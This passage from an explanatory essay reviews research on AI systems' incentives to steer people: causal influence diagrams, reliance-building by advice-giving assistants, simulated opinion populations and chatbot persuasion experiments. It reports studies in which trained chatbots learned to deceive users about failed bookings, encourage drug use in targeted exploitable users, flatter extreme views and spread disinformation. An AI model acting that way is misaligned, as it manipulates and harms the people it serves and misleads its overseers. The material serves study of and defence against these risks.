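That restraint disappears if the curve meets the line more than once. Suppose some supporters vote only if the measure seems to have a chance, so that it gets 30% of the vote after any forecast up to 45%, rising steadily to 60% at a forecast of 55% and staying there. A forecast of 30%, 52.5% or 60% would then come true. The measure fails after the first and passes after the other two. A reward for accuracy alone scores all three equally, so a forecaster can decide the vote without ever being wrong.

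## When an optimizer gains by steering people, and how its influence can grow

The forecaster with three accurate forecasts to choose from can decide the bridge vote, but it scores the same whether the measure passes or fails. If its operator added a small bonus for every yes vote, forecasting 60% would score higher than any other choice. The residents would react to forecasts as before and the reachable set would not change, but the forecaster's score would now favor one part of that set.

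### A path through people to the score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for such reasons in a system's design by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has one node for the AI's decision, one or more for its score, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For a recommender that scores a point per click, one arrow goes from the choice of posts to clicks, another from that choice to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks.

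Suppose the AI follows its best policy. Keep its decision as it is, but give some variable $X$, such as the user's opinions, the value it would have had under a different decision $d$. If the expected score changes, the AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$. In symbols, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, given what the AI observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to the score.

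A two-week example with invented numbers shows the path's effect. A recommender can post a calm article about the bridge, which gets 0.5 clicks per user this week, or an angry one, which gets 0.4. The angry article leaves users agitated, and agitated users click 0.8 times the following week instead of 0.5. Over the two weeks, the calm article leads to 1.0 clicks per user and the angry one to 1.2, so the recommender posts the angry one. If users read the angry article but stayed calm, the total would be only 0.9, so the change in their mood accounts for the other 0.3.

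Cutting either link removes the incentive. If the angry article can't agitate anyone, it earns 0.9 and the calm one wins. The same happens if it does agitate people but the designers score the second week by how users would have clicked in their original mood. The result holds in general because if the decision doesn't affect $X$, then $X$ is the same under every alternative, and if $X$ doesn't affect the score, changing it doesn't change the score.

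Everitt and colleagues propose cutting the second link by rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender still gains by finding posts the user would like, but not by changing what she likes. This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already changed, the effect of those posts re-enters the reward. One remedy they suggest is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

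An agent has an incentive to control something only if it can influence that thing and would gain by doing so. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no move that makes this happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to criticize a 2019 definition that counted anything an agent would gain from controlling, whether or not it could. Similarly, users' original opinions affect clicks, but no later post can change them.

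A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible but doesn't show how strong it is. If agitated users clicked 0.55 times instead of 0.8, the diagram would look the same, but the angry article would score 0.95 and no longer be the better choice. Estimating the size of an effect requires data on behaviour. Measures such as performative power are meant for this purpose. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm.

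A path also does not imply that the optimizer prefers a particular outcome. With or without the bonus, the forecaster's announcement affects the votes, and the votes affect its score, but only the bonus gives it a reason to favour a yes result.

### Influence without an incentive

A system can change people even if changing them does not raise its score. Suppose the angry article gets 0.6 clicks in the first week and the designers still score the second week by users' original mood. The angry article then earns 1.1 and the calm one 1.0. The recommender posts the angry article and agitates its users, although their agitation adds nothing to its score.

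*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) says that removing an AI's incentive to influence part of the world makes the AI safe only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated disturbances are unlikely to do harm. The paper deals with "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. Its method trains an AI on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, scoring each action as if people held the beliefs they would have had under some default action. Stability is needed because the AI's real actions still have side effects on beliefs. The paper compares something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

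They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. This is a hypothesis, and they call proving stability an open problem. The hypothesis is more plausible for a town of anchored residents than for one whose residents have no anchors.

The method also needs a causal model of the users. Experiments can't identify the effects the method relies on beyond a single time step. This is because nobody observes the same person both with her beliefs changed by the AI and with the beliefs she would otherwise have had.

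### Incentives that training brings out

Some systems have an incentive to change people but never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own future data. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, by changing its users' interests to make them more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Likewise, if the bridge's opponents stop using the assistant, average support among its users rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

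Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a learner that considers only its present reward should ignore the benefits of changing its users, because they come later. To test this, they had learners play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past actions. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 a round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner that considers only its present reward should still defect.

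Standard reinforcement learning did defect. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when learners were compared, so copying often spread cooperation through large populations. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed without any copying in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its successive actions were usually the same, which made cooperating look as profitable as defecting.

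In a simulated news recommender, the same change (adding population-based training) made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, so tests of weaker systems would not have revealed it. The simulation assumes that seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, so the result is evidence about what training can bring out, but not about whether news feeds change real readers.

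As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to the next learner to arrive there. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. They also warn against rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are, because that would give it an incentive to obstruct changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

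### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask when it is right to score a recommender by its users' original opinions. In their model, how a person evaluates the AI's actions depends on a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and those actions can change $\theta$.

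Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. In his natural state, Bob gives the content −100 and its absence 10. Once converted, he gives the content 100 and its absence −100. Over three rounds, the verdict on the AI depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores each round | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracies every round |
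|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is in that round | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

An AI that maximizes the middle row converts Bob, because two rounds of approval from the new Bob outweigh the old Bob's objection. If there were only two rounds in total, it would leave him alone, because conversion would score 0 and inaction 20. An AI that maximizes the bottom row would convert him even if there were only one round.

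Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks resemble the middle row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. They compare the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings to the bottom row. Raters judge a response after reading it, so their ratings reflect any change it has made to their views.

The obvious rule for Bob's case, letting the original person decide, gives an answer most people would reject in another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. If Bob's later judgment is suspect and Diana's is sound, no rule based on these numbers can get both cases right, because the cases are mathematically identical. Telling them apart takes information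 from outside the model, such as how the person's preferences came to change.

Scoring by initial preferences has other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The AI may also gain by changing the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates that life at −10 a round.

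Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes some incentives but not others. A one-round horizon protects Bob if he scores each round as it happens. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about prefers the result to having no AI, or is indifferent between the two. This protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, because Diana objects when she is tired.

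### Reliance as something the AI can change

In the linear models, the influence gains in $B$ were constants. A chatbot may be able to raise its own gain by getting people into the habit of following it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this for one person and an AI that can only give advice. *Reliance*, earlier the weight on advice in a single decision, is here the fraction $\varepsilon$ of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the message recommends with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

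$$\varepsilon' = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds reliance, $1-\varepsilon$ is how much further reliance can grow, and $\delta$ is the share of reliance that fades each round. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone. If every message has the same $\eta$, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. If $\eta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the driver ends up following the advice half the time.

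When her reliance $\varepsilon$ is 0, the AI has no power over what she does, and when it is 1, the AI chooses her actions. In between, as with a single decision, one message can change the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$, because with probability $1-\varepsilon$ she acts as she would have anyway.

This limit does not stop an AI from building people's reliance on it, which raises the limit itself. That weakens a long-standing argument in AI safety that an AI is safe if it can only answer questions, because people can ignore the answers. Suppose a regulator confirms at launch that reliance is zero, and afterwards checks that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current $\varepsilon$. Every message will pass, because the limit holds by arithmetic at any level of reliance. But one reliance-building message raises $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $\eta$, and later ones raise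 it further. Such a message can recommend what the person was going to do anyway, so a filter for messages that change behaviour would not catch it.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures the person's power by the value she can secure through her own choices if the AI sends the worst possible messages. Each round is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and a reward one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is below 1, so her total value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

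The model needs what Oberman calls the *echo* assumption to guarantee that more reliance always means less power for her. The assumption is that, for any action she could take, some message or random mixture of messages recommends that action and leads to the same results. An AI she relies on more can then always imitate one she relies on less, by using the extra reliance to recommend whatever she was about to do. Without echo, more reliance can hurt the AI, for example when its only possible message is "do B" but it does better if she does A. The assumption is realistic for a chatbot that can write any text.

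The guaranteed value she loses is then at least zero and at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single diversion can spoil everything that remains, and the other because a diversion can happen in every round. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and reliance is 0.05, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the same reliance gives a bound of 20, which is the maximum possible, so the bound rules nothing out.

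The true loss may be much smaller than the bound. In Oberman's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone she always does the hard task, but the AI can direct her to the easy one. A bad choice doesn't affect later rounds, so the guaranteed loss is $\varepsilon$ per round. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reliance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this adds up to 1, a twentieth of the bound.

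Power in this sense depends on what the AI could do. If it always recommends the hard task, she loses nothing, but she can still guarantee herself only $1-\varepsilon$ per round, because she could not fully resist if the advice changed.

### When building reliance pays

In Oberman's model, the AI's reward is the user's approval, which has two parts. The first depends on the message. It is highest for the most helpful answer and $c$ lower for a message that builds reliance. The second part is $\alpha\varepsilon$, which is included because a user who already defers to the AI questions it less and rates the same answer higher. A message can therefore also raise approval indirectly, by increasing reliance.

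Starting from zero, one reliance-building message adds $\eta$ to reliance. In the next round this is worth $\alpha\eta$ in approval, and in each later round a share $\delta$ of it has faded. With future rewards discounted by $\gamma$, the message pays for itself if

$$\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

An AI less patient than this threshold never builds reliance. If the causal path is cut, either because messages can't build reliance ($\eta = 0$) or because reliance adds no approval ($\alpha = 0$), the threshold is at least 1, so no AI with $\gamma$ below 1 builds reliance.

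Oberman's numerical example sets $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. An AI with $\gamma = 0.95$ is patient enough if the relationship has no end. But suppose that reliance returns to zero after each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round pays off in the other 14, for a total of

$$0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097.$$

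This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the best policy is to answer helpfully throughout. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, which makes building reliance the better policy.

The abrupt change in incentive produces only a small change in behaviour. In a 16-round session, the AI sends one reliance-building message, at the start, and reliance rises to 1%. A second message would not be worthwhile with only 14 rounds left. In a 30-round session, the best policy sends 12 such messages and reliance reaches about 11%. With no resets, the AI sends 64 and stops at about 47%, because each further message adds less reliance. An AI that gives future rewards more weight ($\gamma = 0.99$) continues until reliance is about 90%.

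None of these figures is an estimate for a real assistant, and the switch between 15 and 16 rounds depends heavily on $c$. If $c$ were 0.05, the AI would gain from building reliance in sessions of seven rounds or more. If $c$ were 0.2, it would not gain at $\gamma = 0.95$ however long the session. The same is true if $c$ stays at 0.1 but 5% of reliance fades each round. If $c$ is zero, the patience threshold is also zero, so even a two-round session gives the AI a reason to build reliance. That case matters because users may well enjoy flattery at least as much as a plain answer.

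The AI in the example also has no reason to prefer one use of its power to another, because approval rises with people's reliance on it, whatever it then recommends. It would have a reason to push people toward a particular vote only if their votes also affected its score.

### Caps and resets

Oberman compares two safeguards imposed from outside the conversation. One is a *cap*, which keeps reliance below a fixed level $\bar\varepsilon$. For example, a navigation app might have to stay silent on a certain share of trips. The person's loss of guaranteed value through reliance is then at most $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, whatever the AI's policy. But if the cap leaves room for one reliance-building message, the AI still has an incentive to send it.

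A *reset* returns reliance to a baseline after a fixed number of rounds. If the baseline is zero and the sessions are short enough, as with 15 rounds in the example, the AI no longer gains by building reliance, but the reset does not limit how much it could build. An AI that builds reliance anyway, perhaps because of a flaw in its training, can raise it from zero to $1-(1-\eta)^{\tau-1}$ in a session of $\tau$ rounds. With $\eta = 0.2$ for each message, reliance reaches 96% in 15 rounds.

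Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which is its weakest point as a practical proposal. Deleting an assistant's record of a user doesn't delete the user's habit of following the assistant. If the habit survives, it carries over into the next session, and a message that wasn't worthwhile for the assistant within one session may be worthwhile over several.

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, copying the best learners favoured cooperation. Choosing among versions of an assistant could similarly favour those that build reliance, even if no single session rewards it. This might happen if a developer trains the assistant only on 15-round sessions but selects versions by how many users remain after six months.

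Neither safeguard undoes past steering. Suppose a person starts in a good situation worth 1 a round, and the AI's advice can lead her into a bad one worth 0 that she can't leave. If her reliance is capped at 5% and the AI always recommends the bad situation, she has a 5% chance of entering it each round and a 92% chance of being in it after 50 rounds. Resets don't prevent this, because the AI can steer her there in any later session.

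This is consistent with the bound on a cap. With $\gamma = 0.9$, losses far in the future count for little, so her expected loss as seen from the first round is about 3.1 out of 10, within the bound of 5. At round 50, however, she has almost certainly lost everything she could once have secured.

### Where the model is too simple

The model uses a single number for a person's reliance on an assistant, whatever the advice is about. But someone may follow nearly all of an assistant's driving directions and none of its voting advice. We could then infer little about their vote from a cap on their average reliance, and a habit of following directions might or might not carry over to politics. Reliance in the model also grows at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad. A driver who keeps getting sent into traffic would presumably start checking the directions again, so reliance would be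 harder to build than the equation implies.

The person in the model either obeys a message or acts as if she hadn't read it. She can't, for example, infer from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model therefore leaves out the reasoning that the limits for rational listeners depend on, and the possibility that a message she doesn't follow still misleads her. This means reliance doesn't measure all of the AI's influence.

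The assumption that her wants stay fixed may matter most. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics that contradicts it. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many residents probably have such a preference about a bridge.

If following advice changes what people want, a cap on reliance no longer limits how far their behaviour can move. Suppose a person's reliance stays at a cap of 10%, but the advice has changed half of the choices she makes on her own. Then the 10% of her behaviour that follows the advice and half of the remaining 90% can differ from what they would have been, for a total of 55%.

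Drift also brings back the question of who should judge. Oberman measures loss by what the person wanted at the start. By that measure, Bob's conversion is a loss, but so is Diana's exercise. Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work, so the model provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

The model also covers a single relationship. To see what it could mean for the town, suppose that the bridge measure has 46% support, both overall and among the 400 residents who use the assistant. About 216 of these users would vote no. If they follow the assistant on this ballot as often as on everything else, it can win over a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them on average. The measure needs 41 more votes, so $\varepsilon$, their reliance on the assistant, would have to be about 19%. With the numbers from Oberman's example, reliance would be 11% in 30-round sessions, which is too low, and 47%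 in an unlimited relationship, which is more than enough.

This calculation leaves out how residents influence each other and how assistants compete. Residents who change their minds may persuade neighbours who never use the assistant, or their neighbours may persuade them to change back. A rival assistant may compete for the same residents' reliance. Oberman's bound covers none of these effects, and it requires a cap that users' reliance cannot loosen. That condition may not hold in a town where the officials who set the cap also take the assistant's advice, which is one of the concerns behind gradual disempowerment.

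## Simulated populations

Simulations can model populations that are too complex for proofs. Older simulations represented each person as a number with a rule for updating it. In newer ones, a language model plays each person, reading what others have posted and writing a reply, and researchers infer the person's opinion from the text. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, explains that prompts replace explicit assumptions about behaviour in these simulations. This allows reactions that nobody wrote into the rules, such as a user who stops defending a view without adopting the opposite one.

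A simulation can't show how real people respond. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the trade-off between online experiments and simulations in studying recommender systems. Online experiments observe real users, but only briefly and under conditions the platform sets. Simulations can explore long-run and hypothetical effects, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

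### Two hundred simulated Reddit users

He and colleagues built their 200 simulated users from the posting histories of real ones. Each had a starting stance and a score for how much that user's stance had varied in the past, which stood for how persuadable the user was. Eighty AI agents then argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. These are the percentages for, unclear and against at the end:

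| Topic | AI agents' side | Without AI agents | With 80 AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | against | 89.4 / 8.5 / 2.0 | 58.8 / 6.0 / 35.2 |
| Abortion | against | 84.5 / 8.0 / 7.5 | 76.0 / 4.0 / 20.0 |
| Feminism | against | 79.5 / 20.5 / 0.0 | 75.5 / 24.0 / 0.5 |
| Brexit | for | 8.0 / 81.0 / 11.0 | 29.5 / 69.5 / 1.0 |

The AI agents' side gained on every topic, though on feminism it gained the equivalent of one user in 200. The largest gain, 33.2 points on capitalism, still left a majority in favour of capitalism. The gain on Brexit was smaller, but it would have reversed the result of a vote among users with a clear stance.

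He and colleagues conclude that AI agents make collective beliefs "programmable", meaning that someone could design interventions that shift a population predictably toward a target. This is hard to reconcile with the feminism result, since the same campaign that won over a third of the users on capitalism won over almost nobody on feminism. They attribute the difference to the strength of the consensus, which they call weak on capitalism, moderate on abortion and strong on feminism. But in the runs without AI agents, support was highest on capitalism and lowest on feminism, the reverse of that order. The number of opponents doesn't explain the difference either, since capitalism had fewer opponents than abortion and opinion on it moved more.

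He and colleagues acknowledge that effects depend on the topic, which makes them hard to predict. Their results support the weaker claim that a large, coordinated group can move simulated opinion a long way on some topics. There is not yet a reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

The threshold of forty AI agents should be interpreted alongside a separate run, in which a single AI agent among 50 users raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% when every user saw its posts. The number of agents therefore matters less than how many people see their posts, and counting suspicious accounts would be a poor way to measure the risk.

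The evidence that belief shifts persist after the AI agents leave is weaker than it looks. He and colleagues found that more of the shift remained at round 50 when the agents left at round 30 than when they left at round 10, and they infer that beliefs start to sustain themselves once an intervention has lasted long enough. But the earlier shift had 40 rounds to fade and the later one only 20. They also report that leaving at round 30 was statistically equivalent to staying to the end. Yet leaving at round 30 left a shift of 5.5 points, whereas in the main experiment on the same topic, abortion, 80 agents that stayed to the end raised opposition by 12.5 points. Either results differ by several points between runs, or much of the shift had already faded.

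### A planner and its public

In the theory behind *Steering the Herd*, a planner who can't lie chooses how accurate each buyer's information is, and buyers also learn from earlier buyers' decisions. Arghal and colleagues tested this theory by having one language model play the car buyers, the planner, and a copywriter who turned the planner's chosen accuracy into an advertisement aimed at a particular buyer.

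The simulated buyers reacted less than the theory assumes to advertisements that confirmed what they already believed, and more than it assumes to those that contradicted it. Public belief therefore had to be stronger before they ignored their own information and followed the herd. In the theory, a herd lasts as long as the planner does not change the accuracy of the signals, but one surprising advertisement could still change a simulated buyer's decision, so a planner had less reason to consider public opinion settled.

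The simulated planner's choices were within 10% of the theoretical optimum for most levels of public belief. When it was paid for sales regardless of quality, it made advertisements less informative at some levels of belief, which is optimal under the theory. It departed from the theory by avoiding very high and very low accuracy, by reducing its spending gradually where the theory has a sharp cut-off, and by continuing to spend when belief was already very unfavourable. Arghal and colleagues interpret the last two as adaptations to buyers who overreact to surprises. They may be right, but a language model that avoids extremes would probably smooth out a sharp cut-off whoever the buyers were. Because the planner's instructions stated its objective and explained that buyers learn from earlier decisions, the result is poor evidence that a language model would look for such a strategy unprompted,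 though it is good evidence that one can find it when given the goal.

When the car was bad, the planner whose objective was sales reduced buyers' welfare by 40–50%, even though it could not lie. A mistaken model of the buyers also reduced performance, as the policy that is optimal for perfectly rational buyers did worse on the simulated ones.

These figures depend on whether the advertisements had the accuracy the planner chose. Arghal and colleagues had another language model estimate that accuracy in 6,000 trials, and the average error was 0.025. This shows that language models are consistent with one another about what an advertisement with an accuracy of 0.7 sounds like, but not that a person who read one would be right 70% of the time. Arghal and colleagues name the lack of human data as a limitation.

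### Systems that learn from simulated users

Other simulations ask what a system learns to do when its users have certain weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users played by language models. They made specific assumptions about those users:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of a chatbot that encouraged them.
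- Users who asked for help with a booking couldn't see that it had failed, and disliked being told.
- Users who asked whether to try something harmful enjoyed it if they did, and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.
- Users with political questions approved of agreement.

The chatbot began as a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

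Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable in this way, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. In the bridge example, 2% of the 400 residents who use the assistant is eight people, far short of the 41 votes the measure needed. Training can produce a chatbot that identifies the people who are easiest to exploit and seriously harms them, without having much effect on an average or a vote.

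The conversations lasted only one or two turns. In Oberman's example, short sessions removed the incentive to build reliance, but only because a reliance-building message lowered the AI's approval at first. Here, the exploitable users rewarded the harmful answer immediately, so short sessions did not protect them. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

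Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, especially when only 2% of users were exploitable.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to compete for simulated audiences. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. Both studies provide evidence about the optimizer, because they apply real training methods to simulated users. How often this would happen in deployment depends on how many real users reward such behaviour, which no simulation can measure.

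Recommender simulations raise a similar difficulty. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated viewers only action and horror films, and the viewers began to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This effect emerged from the language model's behaviour, whereas in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the rule that exposure increases interest was programmed in. But a language model playing someone with a long history of browsing horror films may simply infer that the person likes horror, even though a real viewer might be bored by then.

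### Do language models change their minds as people do?

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models then played the original poster and judged each reply. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

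The models also erred in different directions. By construction, half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 was persuaded by about 33% of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by about 80%. Gemini's figure fell to about 20% when it had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. The choice of model or instructions can therefore change a simulated influence gain by a factor of two to four. Averaging over several models might not solve the problem, because they agreed with one another much more than with people. For example, people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models shared a tendency to be persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post.

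In groups, language models tend to conform more than people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used language models to create "digital twins" of 341 people, based on each person's demographic details and personality scores. The people had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far a person's rating was from the average of the ratings they saw and how far they then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It averaged 0.47 for models without a reasoning step and 0.37 for models with one, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded the human figure. The twins also predicted poorly which individuals would change their minds.

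Richer personal information doesn't remove the problem. In Chuang, Tu and colleagues' *DEBATE* (2025), 2,788 Americans in groups of four privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, discussed it with the other three and rated it again. Their language-model twins received each participant's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first public post. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups of twins played by Llama-3.1-8B. Public posts showed the same pattern, but the difference was smaller than the margins of error. One participant distrusted the major news organizations throughout, while the twin ended up at the opposite end of the scale.

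Training can correct much of this. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human discussions, the spread of private opinions in new groups fell by 0.06, closer to the human figure but slightly too small. The improvement carried over to topics not in the training data. But the discussions lasted about half an hour, so they provide little evidence about how opinions change over weeks.

Conversations between people and chatbots show the same asymmetry. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found that the opinions of its 266 participants barely shifted, while the chatbots moved substantially toward the participants' positions.

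Some simulated groups follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model of averaging with anchors. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a good fit for most of the language models it tested, with average susceptibilities above 80%. If everyone had a susceptibility of exactly 80%, a shift shared by the whole group would shrink by half in about three rounds. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) also finds that simulated averages are often close to the model's predictions, but that the agents change position abruptly where the model predicts gradual change.

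The fit can also fail because an agent's anchor can differ from its starting opinion. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinions can't leave the range of the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) shows that in some families of language models they do, because the agents drift toward their anchors. Researchers can assign a simulated user an opinion, but the language model's training may have left it with another. This could explain He and colleagues' feminism result. If their simulated users had a strong anchor in favour of feminism, the AI agents would have been working against the language model's training rather than anything in the Reddit data. Repeating the experiment using several language models to simulate the public would help to settle the question.

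### What too much conformity would do

Excess conformity does not simply exaggerate a campaign's effect, since conformists also follow the majority that the campaign is trying to change. A deliberately crude model shows what it can do. Suppose that 200 residents all start in favour of the bridge. In every round each resident posts an opinion, reads three random posts and adopts the majority view among them. A group of AI agents also posts once a round, always against. If a fraction $p$ of the posts are against, a resident ends the round against with probability

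$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

In a less conformist version, residents do this only half of the time and otherwise return to their starting view. The long-run share of residents against the bridge is then, on average:

| AI agents | Residents always follow the posts | Residents follow them half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 100% | 6% |
| 80 | 100% | 19% |

The fully conformist town has a threshold at 25 AI agents. With 40, opposition passes 50% in the eighth round. If the agents leave before then, opposition dies out, but if they leave afterwards, the residents convert each other until everyone is opposed. The less conformist town has no threshold, and opposition always disappears once the agents leave.

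Overly conformist agents could therefore produce the threshold and the lasting shift in He and colleagues' simulation on their own. Real forums may have both, since people conform too. Rerunning the simulation with agents fine-tuned on human discussions, as in *DEBATE*, would be a better test of whether either effect still appears.

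## Experiments on people: how far AI persuasion moves them and how long it lasts

Simulated users are too unreliable to estimate the influence gain, so it has to be measured in experiments on people. In the largest of these, one text conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on a policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift was gone within months.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

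In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated it again. Each participant's partner, chosen at random, was a human persuader, a persuasive chatbot or a control chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

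The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The shifts below are relative to the control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
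|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. In a pooled analysis of the first two experiments, the chatbots led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it. No individual human did better than the chatbots' average.

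The chatbots lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to roughly human length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Without those limits, a chatbot's reply averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can say in a conversation. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more, but it suggests that a platform could reduce a chatbot's influence by limiting both.

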